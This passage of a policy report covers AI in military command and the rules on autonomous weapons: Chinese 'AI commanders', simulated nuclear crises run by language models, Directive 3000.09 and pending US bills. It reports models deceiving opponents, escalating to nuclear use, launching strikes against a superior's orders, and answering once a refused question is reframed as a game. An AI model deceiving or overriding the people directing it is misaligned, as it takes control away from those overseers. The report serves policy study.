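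The third reason is escalation. Suppose two armies face each other across the river, and each has software that is allowed to answer an attack within seconds. A human captain might telephone before responding to a patrol that strayed over the border, but the software could launch a counterattack, which could lead to an artillery barrage before either government knows anything has happened. Governments may still see a benefit in giving up some control. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study of language models in nuclear crises, cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control.

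### When advice already amounts to command

The strongest objection to a line between advice and command is that advice can be just as deadly. Suppose a squad's handheld device marks a hedge as an enemy position, the sergeant has three seconds to decide whether to fire, and the squad kills the people behind the hedge. Software that plans next week's work for a brigade's engineers operates at a much higher echelon, but staff have days to check its plan and can correct it by telephone. In this case, a rule that permitted AI in squads but not in brigade headquarters would ban the safer of the two uses.

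Echelon still matters, because an order from brigade reaches more people than one from a sergeant. But it is a poor substitute for assessing how much harm an error could do and whether anyone would have time to prevent it. In the *WARBENCH* tests, the small models that would best suit squads also gave the most unlawful advice.

A long run of accepted recommendations creates a similar problem. Suppose a major has approved 200 in a row. If one recommendation in 20 were bad and the major caught four out of five of those, there should have been about eight rejections, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly one in 3,500 (0.96²⁰⁰). Either the software gives bad advice much less often than that or the major has stopped checking. An army could find out which by inserting bad recommendations during exercises and counting how many the major rejects. If the major rejects none, the software is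 making the decisions that the major signs.

Some officers would reply that slower headquarters get destroyed. *AI is about to reshape command structures*, a Defense One article by an Army reserve officer who studies strategy, argues that large command posts have become easy targets for missiles and drones, and that AI agents would allow much smaller staffs. A team the officer led at CSIS compared designs for such a staff in three scenarios: a blockade, missile strikes and an island landing. The design that performed best in all three kept people in the loop and had the agents continually revise plans for the commander to refine. Smaller staffs therefore don't require an AI commander, though they leave fewer people to notice a bad recommendation.

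The strongest argument against opponents of AI command is that AI might someday command better than people. If software could reliably capture a farm with two soldiers wounded, and lieutenants averaged five, keeping the lieutenant in command would mean an average of three more soldiers wounded each time. Nobody has shown such an advantage outside games and simulations, where the rules are known and the score is clear.

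### The AI commanders China has built

Chinese institutes have gone further than most in building programs that command in such games. In September 2017 Prophet 1.0, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, beat human teams seven to one in a wargame without human help, and that December it beat top teams three to one. In April 2018 Xiao Yi, a program presented at a competition held by a Chinese rocket institute, reportedly beat players from the Academy and Tsinghua University six to two. China Brief's *Learning Without Fighting* describes these programs as early "AI commanders" and warns that moving from games to real battle will be hard. The two programs won 16 of 20 matches, which is an impressive record but a small sample, and Xiao Yi's opponents came from research institutions, not combat units.

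A later program, AlphaWar, played so much like a person that experienced strategists failed to identify it as a machine. Chen reports in *Chinese AI plays war games like a human* that it still trailed the best strategists in coordinating units and using weapons.

The program closest to a full AI commander runs only in a laboratory, at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College in Shijiazhuang. This "virtual commander" holds supreme command in large computer wargames involving every branch of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Engineers led by Jia Chenxing modeled it on human commanders, including their personalities and flaws, as Chen reports in *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*. They did so because too few real commanders were available for simulations, according to EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander*.

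The virtual commander allocates forces and accepts losses by itself, but only in simulations. China forbids AI to lead real forces. Under the principle that "the Party commands the gun", only the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that heads the armed forces, may mobilize the PLA.

### A battalion's digital chief of staff

In March 2026, researchers led by Bo Huang at China's National University of Defense Technology published a paper on an AI agent for battalion headquarters. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) reports that they have already built it into a command platform. The agent uses a language model and live battlefield data to look for critical information requirements, the unknowns on which a mission's success depends. Language models scored lower on identifying these requirements than on any of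 the other eleven steps in *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning.

The researchers tested the agent in a simulated beach landing against five military experts with an average of 12 years' service. During simulated jamming, it recalled important information with more than 90% accuracy, which the experts could not match. At one point it detected an enemy armored battalion moving and recognized that the enemy's reserves had not been located, which could have meant an ambush.

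Reports differ on what the agent did next. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, a Romanian account, says it recommended sending scouts, while La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026), from Peru, says it assigned them. An officer could have rejected a recommendation, but an assignment would mean the software was already giving orders. The recommendation seems more likely, because the agent's main job is to tell commanders what they don't know.

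The best-known result is that the agent sped up the OODA loop by 43%. The American strategist John Boyd developed this model, which describes fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Drinkall explains that it shaped the American belief that the side with the faster cycle tends to win. CW Pakistan says the command team acted 43% faster than before, so the figure seems to compare a team with and without the tool, despite headlines about AI beating commanders. The figure doesn't measure whether the decisions were better, and even as a measure of speed it is ambiguous. Working 43% faster would cut a ten-minute cycle to about seven minutes, while a cycle 43% shorter would take 5.7.

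The agent relies on records of a commander's past decisions, and a new commander has few. Its developers trained it for beach landings and have not fully tested it in cities or mountains, according to DonanımHaber's *Çin, Tayvan simülasyonunda yapay zeka komutanını sınadı*. Learning from a commander's record could also teach the agent to agree with that commander. The PLA's newspaper has called AI that alters facts to suit its user's biases a "severe threat", as Liu (2026) reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*.

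Claims that China has deployed the agent deserve some caution, since the press accounts come largely from one South China Morning Post story. In January 2024 the newspaper linked a military laboratory to Baidu's language model, citing a paper in the same Chinese journal, and Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* disputes that the paper showed this link.

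Other Chinese products connect planning more directly to weapons. *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that in a recent PLA exercise, a system from the arms maker Norinco sent out drones, modeled the battlefield from their data, devised strike plans, distributed firing information and carried out follow-up strikes. This was close to command of a small force unless an officer approved each strike, which would make it a fast version of what the Maven system does.

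### What the PLA's newspaper says, and what the purges suggest

The Chinese military's official position is that people stay in command. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles that PLA Daily published between January 2018 and June 2026. The number stating that a human commander keeps final authority over AI-enabled operations or responsibility for them rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

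Much of that increase reflects growing interest in AI generally. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share affirming human authority rose from 4.7% to 6.1%. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, nearly matching the growth in affirmations. The newspaper has steadily repeated its position more than it has intensified it. Lim counted articles by keyword, and what an official newspaper is willing to print may differ from what officers think or what the PLA buys.

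Some senior officers want more automation. In August 2026 Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who directs the PLA's Army Engineering University, wrote in a leading Chinese defense journal that algorithms should create optimal plans and AI should automate decisions in real time. Sizov (2026) describes the article in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, on a Ukrainian news site. PLA researchers have generally treated AI command and control as the next big step, though a distant one, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*.

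Lim argues that Xi Jinping's purges push China toward relying on AI despite the official line. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. That left only Xi and a career discipline inspector on the seven-member Central Military Commission. In a separate study of thousands of PLA procurement requests, the American researchers Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul had concluded that China's leaders distrust their own chain of command and may use AI to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

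The vacancies are documented, but the motive is inferred. Armies that have had no such purge are buying similar software, so distrust of officers can't be the whole explanation. PLA Daily gives almost no support to the idea of replacing commanders, although it could hardly publish that the leader's purges had created the need.

The purges might also make the software worse. An officer who has watched superiors disappear has good reason to report that a half-trained battalion is ready for war. Planning tools that draw on readiness and supply reports would then produce plans that rely on a battalion that can't fight. Software that finds ships or tanks in sensor data is much less vulnerable to this. The commission's disciplinary rules, introduced in late 2025, condemn faked combat readiness and invented exercise results, so the leadership knows about the false reports. But Lim found no PLA Daily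 article that linked fear of the purges to the quality of the data behind military AI.

Another difficulty is that the battalion agent works worst for commanders with no recorded decisions, and a purge fills headquarters with such commanders.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models run eight invented countries, which tests escalation more directly than a battalion exercise does. Each country could choose among 27 actions, from negotiations to nuclear attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts that all the models escalated significantly at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally made sudden violent or nuclear choices.

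Those outliers matter more than the averages, because a general who launches a nuclear weapon after 99 days of peace still looks peaceful on average. In January 2025 two scholars at China's National Defense University, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, cited the experiment in a PLA Daily article arguing that AI must remain under human control.

Rivera's study had no human players for comparison, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) did. Its 214 national security experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and language models then simulated teams facing the same decisions. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted with changes in the scenario. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so the models were poor stand-ins for particular people.

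In the newest of the well-known studies, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders of nuclear-armed states. The models could announce one intention and act on another, and they sometimes did so to deceive. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare. Threats more often led opponents to escalate than to comply, and no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when losing badly.

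Payne's result is alarming, but it doesn't mean AI would use nuclear weapons in 95% of real crises. The models were playing a game that allowed nuclear use, and no real cities were at stake. AI companies have since replaced all three models. Some governments have also promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, so making a language model head of state is an extreme test rather than a realistic plan.

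Later work shows how much the setting matters. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) gave nine models the same history of nine rounds in a contest over a resource called "oranium". It then asked each for a single decision on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch), varying only the language of the question. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the researchers presented the same choice as a move in an academic game.

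These findings weaken any claim that Payne's percentages would carry over to a real crisis. They are also a problem for an army that wants an AI commander, because two allied headquarters could describe the same border incident in different languages and get different orders. Better reasoning may not solve this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* also describes simulations in which models with enhanced reasoning remained dangerous and some launched nuclear strikes against a superior's orders. The paper adds that there is still no way to verify beforehand that an advanced model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

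## United States rules on autonomous weapons

The United States regulates autonomous weapons through tests and approvals. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) notes that no American policy bans them, though some officers believe otherwise. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements in the Pentagon's office for defense against small drones, said that policy required a human to authorize an attack at some point in the decision cycle. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong". Under Defense Department Directive 3000.09, senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop and use them. Once approved, such a weapon may select and attack targets by itself.

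### Two approvals for a tank-hunting drone

If the Army wanted a drone that flies beyond radio range and attacks any tank it finds in a certain valley, three people would have to approve the project before formal development started: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They must verify that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate levels of human judgment and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. The drone must also keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and break off or request an operator's input if it can't. At this stage, the officials need only a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.

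The Army needs a second approval before it can field the drone, and the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research chief among the officials who approve it. These officials must see test results and a completed legal review. They also check that trained operators can readily understand the controls, that someone will monitor the drone for changes that could make it fail, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior.

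Each approval covers a particular use. If the Army later wants the drone to attack trucks as well, or to search for targets in towns, and the change is substantial, it must get both approvals again. Field commanders may not expand the use themselves.

Many weapons skip this senior review. The examples below apply the Directive's rules to weapons like those in earlier sections.

| Example | Senior review? | Reason |
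|---|---|---|
| A munition that pursues a truck an operator has selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| The same munition with an added mode for finding trucks by itself | Yes | One of its modes is autonomous |
| A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | No | It defends a crewed ship against objects, under supervision |
| The same gun, set to fire at swimmers | Yes | The exemption does not cover attacks on people |
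| A supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat from drones | No | It defends a deployed uncrewed vehicle against objects |
| A device that automatically jams enemy drones | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
| A swarm with orders to destroy tanks in a kill box | Yes | It selects each tank itself |
| A program that recommends trucks for attack | No | The Directive does not cover it |

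All of these weapons except the recommendation program must still pass testing and allow appropriate human judgment, even if they are exempt from senior review. The exemption for defensive weapons covers "materiel" targets, which probably include aircraft, even those with a pilot inside, so a new system like the Patriot could skip the review if a crew supervised it.

A semi-autonomous weapon also loses its exemption from review if its owners intend it to work autonomously in any of its modes. An official could record Anduril's Altius as semi-autonomous because the company requires an operator to make the final decision, and the drone would avoid review without any change to its software. The Directive calls for written documentation of such decisions but does not require the Pentagon to publish it.

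### What the tests have to show

The Directive requires tests to show that a weapon works as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". It sets no maximum error rate, but it requires the under secretary for research to establish minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Any weapon that fires can hit the wrong target, so some tolerance for error is unavoidable and someone has to decide how much to accept.

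Even a modest reliability requirement takes many trials to verify. To be 95% confident that the tank-hunting drone picks a wrong target less than once in 100 attacks, testers would need 299 independent trials without an error (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). The result would hold only for conditions like those in the trials, so it would be of little use for predicting the error rate in a muddy spring or against an enemy who has started putting sheet-metal turrets on farm trucks.

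If a company made one significant software update a month, repeating all the trials each time would take 3,588 trials a year. The Directive requires less. Testers must check that an update has not degraded critical safety features, and they should use simulation where feasible. This is a reasonable compromise for a drone whose software must keep up with enemy jamming, but a simulation can include only the enemy tactics that its programmers have thought of.

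### Who can waive the review

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need" at the request of any official who conducts it. The Directive doesn't define urgent need or specify when a waiver expires. A waiver removes only the need for these officials' approval, so the Army would still have to test the tank-hunting drone, but the officials would not have to verify the results before soldiers used it.

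The defense policy law for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary of defense to notify Congress's defense committees of any waiver within 30 days and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to the statutory text published by the Emerging Technology Observatory. A weapon could therefore be in combat for a month before lawmakers heard of the waiver. Two older reporting duties, listed by the Congressional Research Service, are to report any change to the Directive within 30 days and to report every year through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the military has approved and deployed.

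These reports go to congressional committees, and the public learns much less. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined in 2023 to say which weapons had gone through the review or would go through it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many weapons the officials have examined, or whether they have ever rejected one. The public record doesn't show whether the procedure is as demanding in practice as it looks on paper.

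### Software that only recommends

The Directive excludes most of the decision-support software described earlier, because it is not part of a weapon. It also excludes cyber weapons, mines and unarmed vehicles. In the first days of the 2026 war against Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. NOTUS does not report that AI chose the school. But if targeting software had passed on the old label, the Directive would not have required anyone to test that software. The munition could have passed all its own tests without revealing the error, because it would have hit the building that an officer had selected.

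The law of war and the rules of engagement still apply to such strikes. For the software itself, the Pentagon relies largely on a 2021 memo with six principles for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten military AI projects, ranging from identifying targets to improving tactical decisions. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

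The review covered only ten of the more than 300 projects the Pentagon has under way, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But the principles are weak by design. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said they are "a memo, right, at the end of the day," and not a department instruction. The division that helps teach the principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled only three of those posts.

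### Why "appropriate" has no fixed meaning

In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government said that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. A ship's crew under missile attack can't examine each target as carefully as staff planning the next day's attack on a bridge. An operator may also exercise more judgment before launch than during the attack, for example by choosing to attack in a valley that civilians have left. The government argued in another 2018 paper that automated targeting can make strikes more accurate and reduce harm to civilians. It does not support an international ban on autonomous weapons.

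A fixed rule could also be satisfied without much thought. If the Directive required a person to approve each target, an operator could comply by approving one after looking at a photograph for 20 seconds. The flexible standard at least allows a reviewer to object that 20 seconds is too short to assess a truck near a village.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, called the Directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns these weapons raise, though it accepted that the Directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having policies and processes (Human Rights Watch, 2023). It also found that the 2023 version revised the 2012 policy without radically changing it.

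Testing can help with some of these concerns, such as the risk that an enemy will deceive the weapon, but it can't resolve the objection that no machine, however accurate, should select a person to be killed. Accountability is a problem even for people who reject that objection. After a bad strike, investigators would have to decide whether the officer had exercised an appropriate level of judgment without a written minimum to compare it with. A flexible standard makes sense for engineers who design very different weapons, but it is a poor limit because almost any arrangement can be called appropriate. The Pentagon could fix part of this problem by publishing what it considered appropriate for each type of weapon it approved.

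### The targeting doctrine and the June memorandum

In the targeting doctrine it revised in April 2026, the Pentagon foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor. Doctrine guides commanders but does not amend the Directive, so the need for senior approval still depends on what the AI initiates. A system that attacks a truck unless an officer stops it is an autonomous weapon and needs both senior approvals, unless it is used for one of the exempt defensive tasks. Neither approval is needed if the system only sends a drone to look at the truck, adds the truck to the target list and drafts the fire order. Much of the shift to monitoring could therefore happen without senior review.

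In June a Defense Department official repeated to NOTUS the Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and added that, according to the Directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The Directive does not require a human in the loop. The official may have meant that a person always decides to launch the weapon. If so, the assurance is true but means little, because it would also be true of a drone that hunts for targets on its own for an hour.

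On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the Directive and ordered annual reviews of it. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also requires AI systems to be rigorously tested, reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it keeps commanders accountable.

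The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A system whose operator can only veto attacks would meet that definition. The text neither keeps nor abolishes the standard of appropriate human judgment, so the Pentagon could satisfy the memorandum with a few new definitions or with a much weaker review. The White House also ordered a separate policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems. That policy could cover the planning and targeting software that the Directive leaves out. Some of the new rules may stay secret, because the memorandum calls for a classified annex.

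Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary a week later. Gallego (2026) feared that a hurried update would cause friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an adversary might deliberately cause such incidents. If an adversary tricked an American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, the ally might close its bases or airspace to US forces. Gallego also asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems, which the Directive does not address.

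Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who co-wrote the automation bias experiments described earlier, led the last revision of the Directive as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS that he was less worried, because the current version was written to adapt to new technology and he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. He is defending his own work, but his argument is partly convincing. Soldiers don't want weapons that may attack them, though that incentive protects civilians less well. Just Security also favors updating the definitions rather than overhauling the Directive.

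The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. As of early December, there was no public confirmation that the Pentagon had issued the update. It may have missed the deadline, or sent a new text to the defense committees without publishing it. The January 2023 version remains the latest public one.

### The Senate text and Kelly's bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the Directive into law. On June 10, 2026, it finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027, the yearly bill that sets defense policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the section on autonomous weapons mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and includes substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly. The committee's Republican majority accepted the section.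 The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Kelly's stand-alone Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, is more detailed than the published accounts of the committee's text. The table compares both with a House bill from July.

| Subject | Kelly's bill | Senate committee text | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Operators can supervise "when appropriate given system design" | Operators can supervise | Human oversight, approval or a human in the loop for intentionally lethal uses |
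| Stopping an attack | Operators can intervene or terminate, with the same qualifier | Operators can intervene or terminate | The Pentagon identifies who is responsible for terminating |
| Fail-safes | Manual control under jamming or deception, with the same qualifier | Manual control | None |
| Records | Target data, the system's logic and the operator's actions | Target data and the system's logic | None |
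| Confirming targets | No second source required | No such rule reported | A second source for five years |
| Testing | The Pentagon's test office must certify the weapon | Existing review becomes law, with testing criteria | No new tests |

The qualifiers in Kelly's bill could greatly weaken its rules. An operator cannot supervise a munition built without a radio, like Russia's V2U. Its maker could argue that supervision is not appropriate for that design. If accepted, that argument would exempt the weapons that raise the most concern from the supervision requirement. All the design rules also apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The Arms Control Association lists the committee's rules without these qualifiers, though its summary is short and may have left them out.

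The fail-safe rule is hard to follow as written, because an operator can't take manual control of a drone whose radio link is jammed. Lawmakers could instead require such a drone to stop attacking, but that would rule out the attacks for which armies most want autonomy.

The rule on records would have more effect. Kelly's bill would require a weapon to save enough information for investigators to examine a mistake such as the swarm's attack on the bus. The weapon might do this by sending the information to another drone before impact.

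Kelly's bill would also let the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation block any weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision. The director would have to certify each weapon after a team playing the enemy had tried to jam and deceive it, and the office would repeat the tests after any significant software update. Unlike the Directive, the bill contains no waiver. The committee also wants the test office to check these weapons, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. With a third of its budget, the office would probably delay new weapons or test them less thoroughly.

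Both Senate texts would create a central record of failures and near misses. Under Kelly's bill, units would have to report every case in which an AI system chose a target contrary to the commander's intent, even if nobody fired. These reports would supply some of the missing evidence on how well human approval catches bad targets. If reviewers at a headquarters rejected 40 bad targets in a year and let 10 through, the Pentagon would know that they had caught four out of five, but only if someone discovered the 10 and officers reported their own mistakes. The bill follows the example of aviation, where safety systems encourage crews to report errors.

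The committee text also bans using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, although it would still allow AI to choose nuclear targets. It would bar the military from using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). NOTUS says this ban also covers planning attacks. If that is correct, the law would affect headquarters software as well as weapons. The text does not specify what a person must do to exercise the required judgment, so a commander could satisfy this part of the law with the same brief approval that might satisfy the Directive today.

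### The House bill

Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, sponsored the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* with Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. They announced the House bill in July 2026. It applies to any use of force that involves an autonomous weapon or an "artificial intelligence-enabled system", so it seems to cover software that recommends targets as well as drones that attack them. The Pentagon would have to identify the people responsible for authorizing, supervising and terminating each such use of force.

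News reports have made the bill sound stricter than it is. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) quotes the requirement that intentionally lethal uses have "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". Because these are alternatives, a commander could choose oversight alone, and an officer with ten seconds to veto an attack arguably provides it.

The rule on confirming targets requires more. For five years after the bill became law, a commander or operator would have to verify every target with a second source or with data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". A patrol's report of mortar tubes in the truck would count. A report that software wrote from one old human tip would probably count too, because AI would not have generated all of it. The bill should have required evidence independent of the system that proposed the target.

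Even so, the rule could stop some attacks that the Directive allows. The tank-hunting drone chooses its targets after it has lost radio contact, so no commander can verify each tank before the attack. The Army could not use the drone this way for five years unless a court or the Pentagon read "target" to mean the whole group of tanks in the valley. The bill has no exception for urgent need.

The bill exempts missile defense and other systems that intercept weapons used against the United States or its forces. Small Wars Journal uses this exemption to argue against requiring real-time approval for every mission. It argues that once lawmakers accept that some threats are too fast for a person to approve each shot, they should ask which other missions commanders can safely limit in advance. This is a fair question, but an incoming missile is an unusual target. Unlike a truck under trees, it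 has no crew, is already attacking, and may kill the defenders if they wait. The argument also overstates what the bill requires, since the bill accepts oversight in place of approval.

The exemption still leaves a gap because it depends on what a system is designed to do. The Patriots that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 were designed to intercept missiles, so such a system would not need a second source even when it fired at a plane. The Directive would still apply to it, because the bill adds to the Directive.

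The bill would require the Pentagon to report to Congress within a year on how far the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. This report could help settle the argument about speed by showing how often human approval had caused the military to miss a chance to attack. However, the Pentagon would write the report itself and has an interest in what it finds. The bill also does not require a count of the wrong attacks that the procedures prevented.

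### Where the defense bill stands

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The House bill, H.R. 9729, went to the Armed Services Committee on July 16, according to House records, and a bill can stay in committee until the session ends. Its ideas could also become law as part of the NDAA. The House committee's version of the NDAA would extend limits on autonomous weapons to mission planning and target selection, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

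In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support in the NDAA for a new autonomous warfare command as uncertain, which suggests that Congress had not settled the bill's final text. The House and Senate must agree on one version, and the president must sign it. Negotiators could keep the Senate's rules on termination and records, the House committee's limits on planning software, both or neither.

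### Money and a new command

The Pentagon is trying to buy autonomous systems in much larger numbers. Its budget request for 2027 includes about $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops, tests and fields them. That is nearly 4% of the $1.5 trillion President Trump requested for defense. Congress had not approved the full request by early December, and the White House was preparing for another stopgap funding bill.

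On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would supply drones and robots to the whole military and join the 11 existing combatant commands. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," Hegseth said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The war in Ukraine supports the argument for using large numbers of drones, which cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties there. It offers less support for removing people from targeting decisions, because human operators still select the targets in most of those attacks.

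Under an internal memo of November 30, the Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by January 7, 2027, and the command is to reach its first operational capability by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed systems quickly and to win "the cost exchange" by destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones. The mission statement does not mention human judgment.

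Accounts differ on how much of this requires Congress to act. Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorized by law. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can establish one under an existing statute and notify Congress, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. The second account is more specific and probably right about the command itself. The Senate would still have to confirm its commander, and Congress may have to pass a law before the command can have its own budget and purchasing authority.

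The Senate committee's bill would create a similar command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own operational test authority. This could speed up testing, because the people who know the drones would run the trials. But the command would also help judge whether drones are ready when its purpose is to field them quickly. That would make the independent test office more important at a time when the Pentagon is proposing to cut the office's budget.

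On October 1 the Army ordered faster work on several of the new systems, including autonomous artillery and combat vehicles, so that it can field them by fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. Under the 2023 Directive, any of these that selected its own targets in an attack would need both senior approvals or a waiver. According to the November memo, if Congress does not pass the legislation for the command, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

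## International proposals and the Geneva negotiations

American rules bind only American forces. For more than a decade, governments have discussed common limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols ban or restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, but none deals with autonomous weapons. Governments in these talks broadly agree that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons, but disagree on whether that law is enough.

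### Ban two kinds and restrict the rest

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a two-part treaty, and many states want something similar. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't adequately predict. For all others, it would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and require human supervision.

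The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) would limit autonomous attacks to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude the many things that are lawful targets only while an army uses them. A bus may be a lawful target while it takes soldiers to the front, but not when it returns with civilians, and a weapon that searches for buses may not distinguish between the two. For the same reason, no autonomous weapon could attack the pickup near the village, even if it carried a mortar, although an operator could still select it.

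These restrictions contain no fixed numbers. The ICRC pointed out at the experts' last session that its preferred measures set no maximum area or time, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The figures below are invented to show how such limits might constrain a ship's missile-defense gun and a swarm of ten tank-hunting drones.

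| Restriction | Ship's gun | Anti-tank swarm | Cost to the swarm's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Missiles only | Tanks only | A mortar crew in a pickup gets away |
| Place | The sector facing the threat | A circle five kilometers in radius | Tanks at its center can drive out in 15 minutes |
| Duration | While an attack is likely | 30 minutes | Drones able to search for two hours use a quarter of that time |
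| Scale | 20 engagements | Four attacks before a new permission | Without a radio link, six drones come back unused |
| Supervision | A sailor can switch it off | An operator can recall the drones | The swarm must turn back if jamming cuts the link |

Limits on where and when the gun can fire would barely reduce its usefulness, because crews already set such limits. A limit on the number of engagements could reduce it more. If the limit were eight and twelve missiles arrived, the gun would not fire at four of them unless someone renewed its permission in time, so a sensible limit would have to exceed the largest attack the crew expects. Singapore raised a similar problem with supervision, arguing that people can't meaningfully intervene when air defenses have only seconds to respond. Norway replied that control need not be constant. If the law requires a person to make a judgment at some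 point, that person must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point.

The limits hinder the swarm much more, especially under jamming. Its owner could loosen them in an empty desert, but near farms the attack is defensible largely because the search is short and covers a small area. The ban on unpredictable weapons should hinder armies less, since a weapon that behaves unexpectedly endangers its users too. Proving that a weapon is predictable is difficult, and the ICRC proposes realistic tests but does not specify what result a weapon needs to pass.

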